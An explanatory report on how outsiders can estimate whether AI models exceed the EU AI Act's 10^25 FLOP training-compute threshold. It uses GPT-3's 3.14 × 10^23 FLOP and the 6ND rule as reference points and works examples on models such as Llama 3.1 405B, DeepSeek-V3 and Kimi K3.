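# Estimating whether AI models fall under the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold, with GPT-3 as the reference point

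## The 10^25 FLOP threshold and why outsiders have to estimate

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024. One chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different kinds of task and which other companies can build into their own products. The large language models behind chatbots are the usual example. Developers have extra safety duties if their model belongs to a smaller class called "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The main test for this class is the amount of computation used in training. If training a model took more than 10^25 floating point operations (FLOP), EU law presumes that it has the capabilities that qualify it for the class.

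Most leading developers do not publish how much compute they used to train their models. Outsiders have to estimate whether a model exceeds the threshold from public information, such as its size, the chips used, its price or its test scores. It helps to compare models against one whose training compute is known. A common choice is GPT-3, a language model that the American company OpenAI described in 2020. Its training took about 3.14 × 10^23 operations, so the threshold is about 32 times GPT-3's training compute.

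### The units and the vocabulary

A floating point operation, or FLOP, is a single addition or multiplication of the kind a chip does when it trains or runs a model. A model's training compute is the total number of these operations used to train it. The EU's threshold, 10^25, is a 1 followed by 25 zeros.

FLOP measures how much computation went into a model, while FLOP/s, floating point operations per second, measures how fast a chip or cluster works. The difference is like that between kilometres and kilometres per hour. People often confuse the two, partly because the spelling is inconsistent. FLOPs is often the plural of FLOP and FLOPS is often the speed, but not every author follows this convention. A chip that performs 10^15 FLOP/s, a round number in the range of recent data-centre chips, would need 10^10 seconds, or about 317 years, to perform 10^25 FLOP. Ten thousand such chips would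 need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, if they all ran at full speed the whole time, which never happens in practice. A chip's speed is therefore not enough to place a model above or below the threshold without also knowing how many chips ran and for how long.

Text copied from official PDFs tends to lose its superscripts, so the 10^25 FLOP threshold appears as "1025 FLOP".

A parameter is one of the adjustable numbers inside a model, and GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. Training changes these numbers a little at a time until the model's outputs improve. A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, often a word or a piece of one. Each token processed in training requires arithmetic with the parameters, so the total number of operations grows roughly in proportion to parameters multiplied by tokens. This is one reason the European Commission, the EU's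 executive and the enforcer of this part of the Act, favours compute as a measure. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) argue that a single compute threshold can replace separate ones for model size and data size, but concede in the same passage that compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

Developers train models in phases. The first, pre-training, usually uses the most compute. The model learns to predict tokens across a huge body of data and picks up its general abilities along the way. Developers then shape the model in post-training, for instance by fine-tuning it on chosen examples or by reinforcement learning, which involves scoring the model's answers and training it to produce higher-scoring ones. An estimate that covers only pre-training can be too low, because the threshold applies to cumulative compute,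 which can include more than pre-training.

### What follows from crossing the line

A model belongs to the systemic-risk class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The compute threshold applies to the first criterion. Under Article 51(2), which the European Commission's *Article 51* page reproduces, a model "shall be presumed to have high impact capabilities" when its cumulative training compute is greater than 10^25 FLOP.

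The presumption depends only on training compute, so the duties can apply without anyone first testing the model or showing that it is dangerous. A developer who disagrees has to make the case that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model that took less compute. An outsider who establishes that a model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP has therefore shown that the presumption applies to it, but not that it is among the most capable models in the world.

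When a model crosses the threshold, its provider (the Act's term for whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name) must also notify the European Commission without delay, and within two weeks at the latest. The two weeks run from when the model meets this condition or, in the words of the Commission's *Article 52* page, "it becomes known that it will be met". The company may know this long before anyone outside it has heard of the model. Large training runs take planning, and companies have to set aside the chips in advance, so the Commission expects providers to estimate their total before the main pre-training run begins. They should notify the Commission then if the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, and otherwise keep tracking the count during training and through the rest of the model's life.

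A notification has to include the provider's compute figure to two significant digits (the Commission's sample is 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP) and describe how the provider arrived at it, including any approximations. So even the official number is an estimate, though the provider has much better information than anyone else. If a provider fails to notify the Commission of a model that meets the condition, the Commission can designate the model anyway and may fine the provider.

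Then come the continuing duties. Every provider of a general-purpose model has to draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. For models with systemic risk, the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page adds four things:

- evaluating the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
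- assessing and mitigating systemic risks at the level of the whole Union;
- tracking serious incidents and reporting them to the AI Office, the Commission's department for this work;
- adequate cybersecurity for the model and for the physical infrastructure it runs on.

The classification matters particularly to developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, because they can be exempt from some of the documentation duties only if the model does not have systemic risk.

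### The lower mark, and where GPT-3 sits

A second, lower threshold, with weaker legal standing, helps determine whether a model is "general-purpose" at all. The Act has no numerical test for this, so the European Commission supplied one in its 2025 guidelines. A model should count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (as text or speech), or images or video from text. The guidelines set out how the Commission reads the law and will enforce it, but they do not bind providers. The criterion is also only indicative. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even at 10^24 FLOP, and a model below 10^23 FLOP can still qualify if it can competently perform a wide range of tasks.

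The Commission chose 10^23 FLOP because training a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data takes roughly that much compute. GPT-3 has 175 times as many parameters but took only about three times as much compute, because OpenAI trained it on far less text than developers were using for small models by 2025.

| | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's mark for a general-purpose model | 10^23 | 0.32 |
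| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10^23 | 1 |
| AI Act's threshold for presumed high-impact capabilities | 10^25 | 32 |
| Commission's sample notification | 2.3 × 10^25 | 73 |

By these numbers, GPT-3 would pass the compute test for a general-purpose model but fall far below the 10^25 FLOP threshold for presumed systemic risk. If someone estimates that another model used no more than about three times GPT-3's compute, they could be wrong by a factor of ten and still be right that the model falls below that threshold. If the estimate is twenty or forty times GPT-3's compute, a much smaller error changes the answer.

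GPT-3 works as the reference because OpenAI published the inputs, so anyone can calculate its training compute without relying on leaks or guesses. Its drawback is its age. Developers have since changed how they build models and now get more capability out of each operation, so a new model trained with the same compute would very likely outperform GPT-3. A multiple of GPT-3's compute therefore measures only the amount of arithmetic, and a model with ten times the compute is not ten times as good.

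### Who has the real figure

The developer knows how much compute a model's training used, or at least has the records to calculate it. The European Commission has the developer's figure once it receives a notification. The public gets neither the records nor the figure. Confidentiality rules cover whatever the Commission obtains under Article 55, including trade secrets. Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting business secrets. It is unclear whether such a list has appeared yet. The list would be of limited help because Article 52 does not require it to include compute figures. It could also include models designated despite using less than 10^25 FLOP, and omit models above the threshold whose providers successfully argued against their classification.

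The Commission's own knowledge is also limited, because it starts from what companies declare. In November 2026, three civil-society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, raised this problem in an open letter to EU leaders. According to Uuk's (2026) summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the signatories object that the most demanding obligations depend on providers' self-declarations, and they want the EU to build the capacity to check such claims, including those about compute use. The signatories campaign for strict enforcement, but the text of Article 52 supports them on this point, since it leaves both the estimate and the notification to the provider. The Commission can demand documents, and according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it sent its first formal requests to providers on 29 August 2026. Those requests concerned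 safety and security, as well as copyright and training-data summaries. If a company put its total at 9 × 10^24 FLOP and did not notify, an independent estimate would be one of the few things that could prompt the Commission to ask.

Everybody else has to estimate a model's training compute. Researchers do this to track how fast compute is growing, and journalists do it to check whether a company is meeting its obligations. Rivals want to know whether they are competing under the same rules. A customer that modifies somebody else's model can become subject to the notification duty itself if the original has high-impact capabilities and the modification is large enough, so it needs to know whether the original is above the threshold.

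Even specialists' careful estimates can leave doubt about whether a model reaches a compute threshold. Epoch AI, a research institute, keeps a database of AI models and their training compute. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, by July 2025 Epoch had identified at least 201 models that reached the lower mark of 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might have, so it was unsure about nearly two in five of the 327 models.

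### Dates, and whether the threshold still stands

The duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). Until then, outside estimates may be the only evidence available for some older models. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act and has been in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category. It left the 2027 date for older general-purpose models unchanged, as Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation* confirms. Fines can now reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models,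 block market access* (2026).

The 10^25 figure is easier to change than most of the Act. Article 51(3) directs the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, using a delegated act, which does not require reopening the law itself. The Commission has come close to doing this more than once. In July 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the regulatory news service MLex that the Commission would brief member states that September on a plan to update the threshold, after France and Germany had pushed for a higher one. An external study for the Commission's research centre by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposed regular reviews. The first draft of the Omnibus, that November, left the threshold unchanged, and Euronews (2025) quoted the technology lobby group CCIA complaining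 about the missed chance to raise an "outdated" threshold. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes, at second hand, an internal note that lists a review among the Commission's priorities for 2026. The Commission still had not committed to an update by April, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months.

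News coverage up to early December 2026 contains no report of a delegated act that changes the figure. On 23 November 2026, the European Commission's Article 51 page still showed 10^25, in a text consolidated to 27 July. This is good evidence that the threshold stands, but not proof, and anyone with money at stake can check the EU's register of delegated acts. A change would move the cut-off without affecting the estimates. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, for example, it would be about 318 times GPT-3's training compute.

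## How GPT-3's figure of 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP is calculated

OpenAI calculated GPT-3's training compute, rather than measuring it, by multiplying the number of parameters in the model by the number of tokens it processed in training, and then by 6. The 6 comes from how a neural network does its arithmetic, and estimates for many later models use it too.

### Six operations per parameter per token

GPT-3 is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most large language models. Nearly all its parameters are weights, arranged in grids called matrices. The model represents each token as a list of numbers. At each matrix, it multiplies these numbers by the weights and adds up the products to make a new list. Each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N parameters performs about 2N operations to process one token. This processing is called the forward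 pass.

At the end of the forward pass, the model has a prediction for the next token, and the training software compares it with the token that really came next. The software then works back through the matrices to find out how to change the weights so that the error shrinks. This backward pass needs two calculations at every matrix:

- how the error depends on the weights, so that the software can adjust them;
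- how the error depends on the list of numbers that entered the matrix, so that the software can carry on to the matrix before it.

Each calculation takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass costs about 4N. The sum is 6N per token. For D training tokens, the training compute C is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

This is the 6ND rule. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used it in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* to study how a language model's performance improves with size, data and compute. Several of them later co-wrote the GPT-3 paper.

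The rule omits the operations used to update the weights, but these are a tiny share of the total. GPT-3's training updated the weights once per batch of 3.2 million tokens. Each update takes a handful of operations per parameter, while the forward and backward passes for one batch take about 19 million per parameter.

The constant of 6 counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations. Some people count them as one, which halves the result. The constant also assumes that the model uses every parameter on every token. The GPT-3 paper uses 3 instead of 6 for T5, an older Google model with two halves, because each token passes through only one half. Mixture-of-experts models need a similar correction.

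### The inputs for GPT-3

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, set out the calculation in an appendix. They used 174.6 billion parameters, which they round to 175 billion elsewhere, and 300 billion training tokens:

6 × (1.746 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) = 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* also gives the total in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the number of operations a machine performs in a day at 10^15 operations per second, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. Dividing 3.14 × 10^23 by this gives about 3,634, which matches the 3.64 × 10^3 in the paper's table apart from rounding. A machine of that speed would have needed about ten years to train GPT-3. The EU's threshold is about 116,000 petaflop/s-days.

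The parameter count can be checked against the model's published dimensions. GPT-3 has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, meaning that it represents each token as a list of 12,288 numbers. Kaplan and colleagues give the number of parameters in a standard transformer's layers as 12 × layers × width², which is 173.9 billion for GPT-3. The embeddings, which are tables that turn tokens and their positions into lists of numbers, add about 0.6 billion, bringing the total to the published 174.6 billion.

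Kaplan and colleagues leave embeddings out of N, whereas the GPT-3 calculation includes them. This changes GPT-3's total by only 0.4%, but it matters for small models, where embeddings make up much of the parameter count. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) compares the two ways of counting. Kaplan's count is 94% lower than the paper's own for a model with 5 million parameters, and 8% lower for one with 900 million.

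The token count, D, is easier to get wrong because it is the number of tokens processed in training, including repeats, which can differ from the size of the dataset. The five collections of text behind GPT-3 held about 499 billion tokens. Training covered less than half of the largest one, filtered web pages from Common Crawl, but went through Wikipedia more than three times. Putting 499 billion into the formula gives 5.2 × 10^23 FLOP, about two-thirds too high. Multiplying the size of each collection by the number of passes that Brown and colleagues report gives about 292 billion tokens, within 3% of their rounded figure of 300 billion.

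### What the rule leaves out

The largest computation that 6ND omits is part of a transformer's attention mechanism. The mechanism compares each token with other tokens in its context, the stretch of text the model can take into account at once. 6ND covers the matrices that prepare these comparisons, because they consist of parameters. It omits the comparisons themselves, which use no parameters and require more computation as the context gets longer.

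Kaplan and colleagues put this cost at 2 × layers × context × width operations per token in the forward pass. GPT-3's context was 2,048 tokens, so:

2 × 96 × 2,048 × 12,288 ≈ 4.8 billion operations

The parameters account for about 349 billion operations in the same pass, so attention adds about 1.4%. Including the backward pass roughly triples both numbers and leaves the ratio unchanged. Over all of training, attention adds about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, which brings the total to 3.19 × 10^23 FLOP.

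The true addition could be somewhat smaller or larger than 1.4%. GPT-3 compares each token only with its neighbours in every second layer, which could reduce the addition to not much more than 0.7%. The formula counts only comparisons with earlier tokens, since GPT-3 uses no others. Software that also computes the comparisons with later tokens and then discards them does twice the work, which would raise the addition to about 2.8%. Brown and colleagues left attention out on the grounds that it typically takes less than 10% of the compute in the models they were comparing.

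For a standard transformer, the ratio of the attention term to the parameter term is simply context ÷ (12 × width). If GPT-3 had the same width but a longer context, with every layer comparing all tokens, the omission would grow quickly:

| Context during training (tokens) | Attention, relative to the 2N of the forward pass |
|---|---|
| 2,048 | 1.4% |
| 8,192 | 5.6% |
| 32,768 | 22% |
| 131,072 | 89% |

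The relevant context length is the one used in training, which can be much shorter than the one a company advertises. If a developer trains mostly on short passages and lengthens the context only near the end, the average stays low. Attention adds proportionally more compute in small models because they are narrow. The smallest model in the GPT-3 family has 125 million parameters and a width of 768, and attention adds about 15% to the compute of its forward pass even at 2,048 tokens. *From Bytes to Ideas* (2025), which uses the same formula for attention, also notes that the term matters most at small scales.

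The European Commission's 2025 guidelines offer providers the 6ND rule and cite Kaplan and colleagues for it, but the Commission seems to have misread their condition. Kaplan and colleagues say the attention term is relatively small if the model's *width* is greater than one twelfth of the context, and they dropped the term because their own models were far wider than that. The Commission's footnote instead compares the *number of parameters* with one twelfth of the context, a test that a model with a billion parameters would pass even with a context of a billion tokens. A model with a width of 4,096 and a training context of 131,072 fails the original test. Its attention term would be 2.7 times its parameter term, so 6ND would miss most of the compute. GPT-3 passes both tests easily, since its width is 72 times the required minimum.

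### The 14.8 days of training

One way to check the total is to multiply the number of chips by their speed and running time, which doesn't require parameter or token counts. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) seems to provide the necessary figures. It lists 10,000 V100 chips (data-centre processors made by NVIDIA), each running at 24.6 × 10^12 FLOP/s for 14.8 days. The product is 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, which appears to match the figure of 3.14 × 10^23 closely.

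The match is circular. Patterson and colleagues explain in their appendix that they calculated the training time by dividing the GPT-3 paper's total of 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP by the speed of 10,000 chips, so multiplying the training time by that speed must return the same total.

The evidence for the number of chips is also weak. Patterson and colleagues cite an NVIDIA press release, which they say "suggests" that OpenAI used 10,000. Brown and colleagues disclose only that they trained on V100s in part of a cluster provided by Microsoft. Patterson and colleagues were estimating energy use, and their estimate would be the same whether 1,000 chips ran for 20 weeks or 10,000 ran for two. They say they only needed one number for their table. So 14.8 days is not a reliable figure for how long GPT-3 took to train.

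OpenAI calculated GPT-3's total FLOP, although a footnote in the same paper lists it among the things that OpenAI "measured". The GPT-3 paper's appendix presents the totals as approximate and shows the multiplication, which reproduces the published number to three digits.

The only new information is the chip speed, which OpenAI supplied in a private communication. It is about 20% of the V100's theoretical peak of 125 × 10^12 FLOP/s. That utilisation is believable, since the four large Google models in the same table reached 28% to 39% on Google's own chips. But we can't work out from the speed alone how many operations the whole run took. Patterson and colleagues define measured speed as operations divided by running time, but don't explain how OpenAI counted the operations. If OpenAI used the 6ND rule for that too, even a measured training time would not give an independent check.

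Other papers have derived training times from the same total. *Carbontracker* (2020), which presents a tool for tracking the energy use of training, assumes that the chips ran at their full theoretical speed. *Astronomia ex machina* (2022), a review of neural networks in astronomy, uses a much lower one. The results differ by a factor of five:

| Source | Speed per chip (FLOP/s) | Chip-days | Days on 10,000 chips |
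|---|---|---|---|
| *Carbontracker* | 130 × 10^12 | 28,000 | 2.8 |
| *Astronomia ex machina* | 28 × 10^12 | 130,000 | 13 |
| Patterson and colleagues | 24.6 × 10^12 | 148,000 | 14.8 |

None of these is evidence for the total, and neither are the many tables that repeat 3.14 × 10^23, such as the one in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They all take the figure from a single multiplication in an appendix.

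The largest version of T5, which has 11 billion parameters, provides a better test of the rule. Patterson and colleagues used Google's own records of measured speed, number of chips and training time to calculate a total of 4.05 × 10^22 FLOP. This is 23% higher than the 3.30 × 10^22 FLOP that Brown and colleagues calculated from parameters and tokens. Neither paper discusses the gap, and the two figures may not cover exactly the same training. Still, the comparison suggests that calculating from parameters and tokens gives a result close to the compute that chips actually perform, though it may be somewhat low.

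### How large the error could be

OpenAI disclosed some of the numbers behind GPT-3's total. Others are calculations or second-hand reports:

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 174.6 billion | Disclosed, and consistent with the published shape |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | Disclosed as a round number |
| Operations per parameter per token | 6 | Calculated, without attention |
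| Total training compute | 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP | Calculated by OpenAI from the three rows above |
| Type of chip | V100 | Disclosed |
| Speed per chip | 24.6 × 10^12 FLOP/s | Private communication from OpenAI |
| Number of chips | 10,000 | Suggested by an NVIDIA press release |
| Training time | 14.8 days | Derived from the total |

The total is probably within about 5% of the arithmetic that the model's design requires. The parameter count contributes almost no error. Attention adds 1% to 3%, and rounding the token count could move the total by a few per cent either way. A realistic range is therefore about 3.0 to 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

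The chips may have performed more than 3.14 × 10^23 operations. Developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results during the forward pass and computing them again during the backward pass. This repeats at most the whole forward pass, which would raise the constant from 6 to 8 and GPT-3's total to 4.2 × 10^23. The GPT-3 paper doesn't say whether OpenAI did this. The Commission lets providers leave out such recomputation, so the lower figure is the right one to compare with the EU threshold.

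The total covers one complete training run of one model. The seven smaller models in the GPT-3 family took another 4.4 × 10^22 FLOP in total, about 14% of GPT-3's own compute. The paper gives no figure for failed starts or preliminary experiments. A second full run is very unlikely, because Brown and colleagues found a bug in how they had filtered the training data and decided that retraining would cost too much. They did not fine-tune GPT-3 for the paper, so there is no post-training compute to add.

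None of these errors could bring GPT-3 close to 10^25 FLOP. They matter slightly more when GPT-3 is the unit for measuring other models. If its true total were 23% higher, like T5's, the threshold would be about 26 times GPT-3 instead of 32. Anyone who has estimated another model's compute in FLOP can ignore this, because they can compare their estimate directly with 10^25.

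## Estimates from published parameter and token counts

If a developer publishes both a model's parameter count and its number of training tokens, outsiders can estimate the training compute with one multiplication. They can also compare the model with GPT-3 directly. Dividing one 6ND estimate by another cancels the 6, which leaves one ratio for size and one for data:

multiple of GPT-3 = (N ÷ 174.6 billion) × (D ÷ 300 billion)

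A result above 31.8 puts the model over the EU threshold, and multiplying the result by 3.14 × 10^23 gives the total in FLOP.

### Llama 3.1 405B

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, is an easy case. It has 405 billion parameters and uses all of them on every token, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

(405 ÷ 174.6) × (15,600 ÷ 300) = 2.32 × 52 ≈ 121

That is 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the threshold. Most of the increase over GPT-3 comes from training on more tokens. Llama has 2.32 times as many parameters as GPT-3, and scaling GPT-3's compute by that factor alone gives 7.3 × 10^23 FLOP. This estimate is 52 times too low and would wrongly place Llama below the threshold.

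*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) tests the 6ND rule on this model. The rule gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP from a detailed calculation that accounts for the length of the training texts.

Attention can explain a gap of this size. Llama's training examples were mostly about 8,000 tokens long, but about 5% of the training used texts of 131,000 tokens. The model has a width of 16,384, so by the formula that gave 1.4% for GPT-3, attention adds about 4% at the shorter length and 67% at the longer one. The weighted average is about 7%, and nearly half of it comes from the long texts. The correction doesn't change the model's classification, because the model is so far above the threshold.

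### Why the parameter count stopped tracking compute

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 1.7 tokens per parameter, in line with the advice of the time. Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that a developer with more compute should use most of it for a larger model and comparatively little for more text.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, argued that this was a mistake. They trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and found that size and data should grow in proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. To demonstrate this, they built Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. It outperformed Gopher, an earlier model also from DeepMind, with 280 billion parameters but only 300 billion training tokens. By the 6ND rule, Chinchilla took slightly more compute than Gopher (5.9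 × 10^23 FLOP compared with 5.0 × 10^23), despite having a quarter of the parameters.

Later developers trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. A ratio of 20 gives the best model for a fixed amount of training compute, but it doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards. Each token a model reads or writes takes about 2N operations, so a smaller model is cheaper to run. A company that expects heavy use can save money overall by training a smaller model on more tokens.

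The European Commission's guidelines give an extreme example, an unnamed language model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens, or about 21,000 per parameter. The total is 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, more than GPT-3's, although the model has about a hundredth as many parameters. The smallest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, has 0.9 billion parameters and was pre-trained on 5.03 trillion tokens, about 5,700 per parameter.

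There is therefore no fixed size at which a model crosses the EU threshold. For a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every token, the size depends on how much text the developer used for each parameter:

| Tokens per parameter | Source of the ratio | Parameters at 10^25 FLOP | Tokens at 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | GPT-3 | 985 billion | 1.7 trillion |
| 20 | Hoffmann and colleagues | 289 billion | 5.8 trillion |
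| 39 | Llama 3.1 405B | 208 billion | 8.0 trillion |

A model would need almost a trillion parameters to reach the threshold at GPT-3's ratio of training tokens to parameters, but only slightly more parameters than GPT-3 if it used Llama's higher ratio.

### Active and total parameters

Using a mixture-of-experts model's total parameter count as N would overestimate its training compute. Parts of such a model consist of many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The other experts do no computation for that token, so Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the active parameters, meaning those used for a given token, as N.

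The choice can change the classification. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters in total, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and its training covered 14.8 trillion tokens:

- with active parameters, 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold;
- with total parameters, 6 × 671 billion × 14.8 trillion = 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the threshold.

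Only the lower figure is right. The Commission's guidelines define the parameter term in their formula as the "total number of model parameters", but they offer the formula only for some dense models, where total and active parameters are the same. Someone who overlooks this condition and uses DeepSeek-V3's total parameter count will get the higher figure, which overestimates its compute by a factor of 18.

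Headlines make the same mistake more likely because they usually give the total parameter count. *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) gives the total in its title, but the active count in the article is about a twentieth of that.

It is risky to guess a model's active parameter count before the developer publishes it. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced a mixture-of-experts model called Kimi K3. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) gave the total as 2.8 trillion parameters and left further details of the architecture and training to a technical report. Before that report came out, the education company DeepLearning.AI estimated in *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* that 50 billion parameters were active. The model uses 104.2 billion parameters per token, about twice that estimate, according to *Kimi K3*,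 arxiviq's summary of Moonshot's report.

The low estimate may have come from the fraction of experts K3 uses. K3 sends each token to 16 of its 896 experts, and 16/896 of its 2.8 trillion parameters is exactly 50 billion. This calculation gives too low a count because some parts of the model process every token, including the attention layers and two shared experts that are not among the 896. If Moonshot had trained K3 on 20 trillion tokens, for example, the estimate of 50 billion would give 6.0 × 10^24 FLOP, while the published figure would give 1.25 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold.

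Published active counts also differ in what they include. One model in *K2-Horizon* is called 36B-A4B, where "A4B" stands for roughly 4 billion active parameters, but the report's table lists 4.665 billion, excluding embeddings. This model has separate embedding tables for input and output, together about 1.3 billion parameters. The input table only needs a lookup, which takes hardly any arithmetic, but the model multiplies by the entire output table to score every possible next token. Adding the output table brings the count to about 5.3 billion, a third more than the name suggests. For the largest model, 375B-A23B, the same correction gives about 25 billion, or 9% more than the 23 billion in its name. Errors of this size matter only for a model already near the threshold.

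If only the total parameter count is available, it still gives an upper limit on the number of parameters used per token. The 36B-A4B model has 37.4 billion parameters in total, so even if it used all of them on every token, it would need 44.5 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP. A low total can therefore be enough to show that a model is below the threshold, but a high total isn't enough to show that a mixture-of-experts model is above it.

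### Frozen parameters

The factor of 6 in the rule applies when training adjusts every active parameter. Developers sometimes freeze part of a model, keeping those parameters fixed while they train the rest, for example to add image understanding to a finished language model.

Erben and colleagues note that a frozen parameter requires 4 operations per token instead of 6. The software skips the 2 operations used to calculate how to adjust the parameter, but it still has to carry the error back through the frozen part to any trainable part that comes before it. If no trainable part comes before it, the software can skip the backward pass there altogether, and each frozen parameter requires only 2 operations per token.

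Suppose a developer adds 10 billion new parameters to a frozen model with 100 billion, places some of them near the start, and trains on a trillion tokens:

(6 × 10 billion + 4 × 100 billion) × 1 trillion = 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP

Treating all parameters as trainable would overestimate the compute at 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Counting only the 10 billion new parameters would be a worse error, giving 6 × 10^22 FLOP and missing almost 90% of the arithmetic in this phase.

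### Which tokens to count

Repeated passes over the same text count towards D, so D can be far larger than the dataset. Another unnamed model in the European Commission's guidelines has 2.6 billion parameters and a dataset of 61 billion tokens, which its developer went through 164 times. The Commission counts this as about 10 trillion tokens and puts the total at 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is above its 10^23 mark for a general-purpose model. Using the size of the dataset as D would give 9.5 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a hundredth of that mark.

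Developers may also report their training phases separately. The smallest K2-Horizon model was pre-trained on 5.03 trillion tokens, then trained on about 0.6 trillion more in what the report calls mid-training, a shorter phase before post-training that also taught the model to handle longer texts. Leaving this phase out would lower the token count by about a tenth. Erben and colleagues suggest applying the 6ND rule to each phase and adding up the results, which also allows a different N for any phase in which part of the model was frozen.

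Token counts from different developers are not exactly comparable because some tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, cut more finely than others. *Motif 3* (2026) reports pre-training on about 12.5 trillion tokens with a tokenizer that can merge several words into one token. The same text would come to more than 15 trillion tokens with any of the other tokenizers in its comparison. The smallest K2-Horizon model has a smaller vocabulary than the other K2-Horizon models, so its tokenizer cuts the same text into more tokens.

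The compute estimate should use the token count from the model's own tokenizer, because the model does its arithmetic once per token, however much text the token holds. Using 15 trillion for Motif 3 would overstate its compute by 20%. The same kind of error can occur when someone knows which public dataset a developer used and takes the token count from the dataset's description, which may be based on a different tokenizer.

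### Models with both numbers

The table applies the rule to models with published counts of active parameters and training tokens. It includes Kimi K2, Moonshot's predecessor to K3. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 15.5 trillion pre-training tokens and rounds the active parameter count to 32 billion. The more precise figure of 32.6 billion comes from arxiviq.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | FLOP | Multiple of GPT-3 |
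|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 121 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 10.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 32.6 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 9.6 |
| Commission's unnamed 1.7-billion-parameter model | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 3.7 × 10^23 | 1.2 |
| K2-Horizon 0.9B | 0.88 billion | 5.6 trillion | 3.0 × 10^22 | 0.09 |

Llama, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were trained on nearly the same amount of data, so the differences in their training compute come almost entirely from their active parameters. Kimi K2 has a trillion total parameters, two and a half times as many as Llama, but took less than a tenth of the compute to train. A 7% correction, or even a 50% one, would not put the pre-training compute of Kimi K2 or DeepSeek-V3 over the threshold.

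### When the token count is missing

Anyone can look up the parameter count of an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer lets people download. The files do not reveal how many tokens the developer trained it on. When that number is missing, it helps to turn the rule round and ask how many tokens the model would have needed to reach the threshold:

D = 10^25 ÷ (6 × N)

A model of GPT-3's size would need 9.5 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, and one with 49 billion active parameters would need 34 trillion. When a model's token count is unknown, it is easier to judge whether the developer is likely to have used that much data than to estimate the count itself.

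The French company Mistral opened a public preview of Mistral Large 4 on 6 October 2026, and Franzen reported 49 billion active parameters. Mistral released the weights at the end of the month (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). In the model's documentation, Mistral (2026) now gives 52 billion active parameters out of 1.05 trillion, plus a separate 1.6-billion-parameter component for processing images. It doesn't explain the change from 49 to 52 billion, which lowers the break-even count from 34 to 32 trillion tokens.

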